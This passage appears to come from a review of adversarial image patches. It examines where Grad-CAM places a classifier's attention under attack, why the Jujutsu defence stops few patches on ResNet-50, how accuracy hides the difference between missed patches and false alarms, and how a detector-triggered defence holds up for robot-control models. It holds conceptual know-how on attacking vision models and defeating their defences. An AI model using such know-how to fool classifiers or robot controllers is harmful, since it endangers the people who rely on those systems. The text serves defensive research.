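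The patch covers 14% of the image, so a randomly placed highest point would fall outside it 86% of the time, rather than the observed 70%. The patch therefore contains the highest point about twice as often as expected by chance. But the attack also uses Grad-CAM to position the patch, favouring regions that already matter to the classifier, so the highest point may have been in the same area before the attack. Testing whether the patch moved it there would require counting how often it was already in that area in the unaltered photographs.

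The result also varies between classifiers, from 81.3% for one to 53.7% for ResNet-50, which was used in the tests against the six defences. With ResNet-50, the highest point lay inside the patch in 46% of images, yet Jujutsu stopped only 0.2% of the attacks. Jujutsu uses a different explanation map, so these two figures are not strictly comparable, but it probably put its box over many of the patches and then failed to identify them as adversarial.

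Grad-CAM maps show which parts of an image a classifier relies on, so they don't measure where people look or what they notice. A map could stay the same after an attack that covers part of the sky in bright stripes, if the classifier still relies mainly on another region. The evidence that people rarely notice the invisible patch comes from the study with 28 participants, not from the maps.

### Detectors in 2026

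Other programs learn to recognise patches from examples. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), detectors take features from a standard vision network and pass them to a simpler classifier, which decides whether the image contains a patch. When the training data included the same type of patch, accuracy ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 across ten types. The paper separately tests types left out of the training data, which matters because an attacker can always make a new type.

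Accuracy combines missed patches and false alarms into one number, although the two errors would affect a guard very differently. If half the test images contain a patch, an accuracy of 0.86 could mean that the detector misses 28% of the patches and never raises a false alarm, or that it finds every patch and wrongly flags 28% of the clean images.

*Detect and Suppress* (2026) shows how much harm false alarms can do when software acts on them automatically. It describes a defence for models that control robots. When a detector detects that a patch is affecting the model, the defence suppresses the internal features associated with the attack. In one test, the patch was an ordinary picture of a robot gripper, not optimised to fool the model. In the harsher of two settings, this picture cut the share of tasks the robot completed to 4.4%.

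With the defence, the robot completed 33.6% of its tasks, about as many as when the defence was triggered at exactly the right times (31.8%). When the defence acted all the time, without a detector, the robot completed none. The gripper picture also did more damage than an optimised patch, with which the undefended robot completed 26.0% of its tasks. Anyone watching the robot's camera feed could presumably see the picture but might take it for part of the robot.
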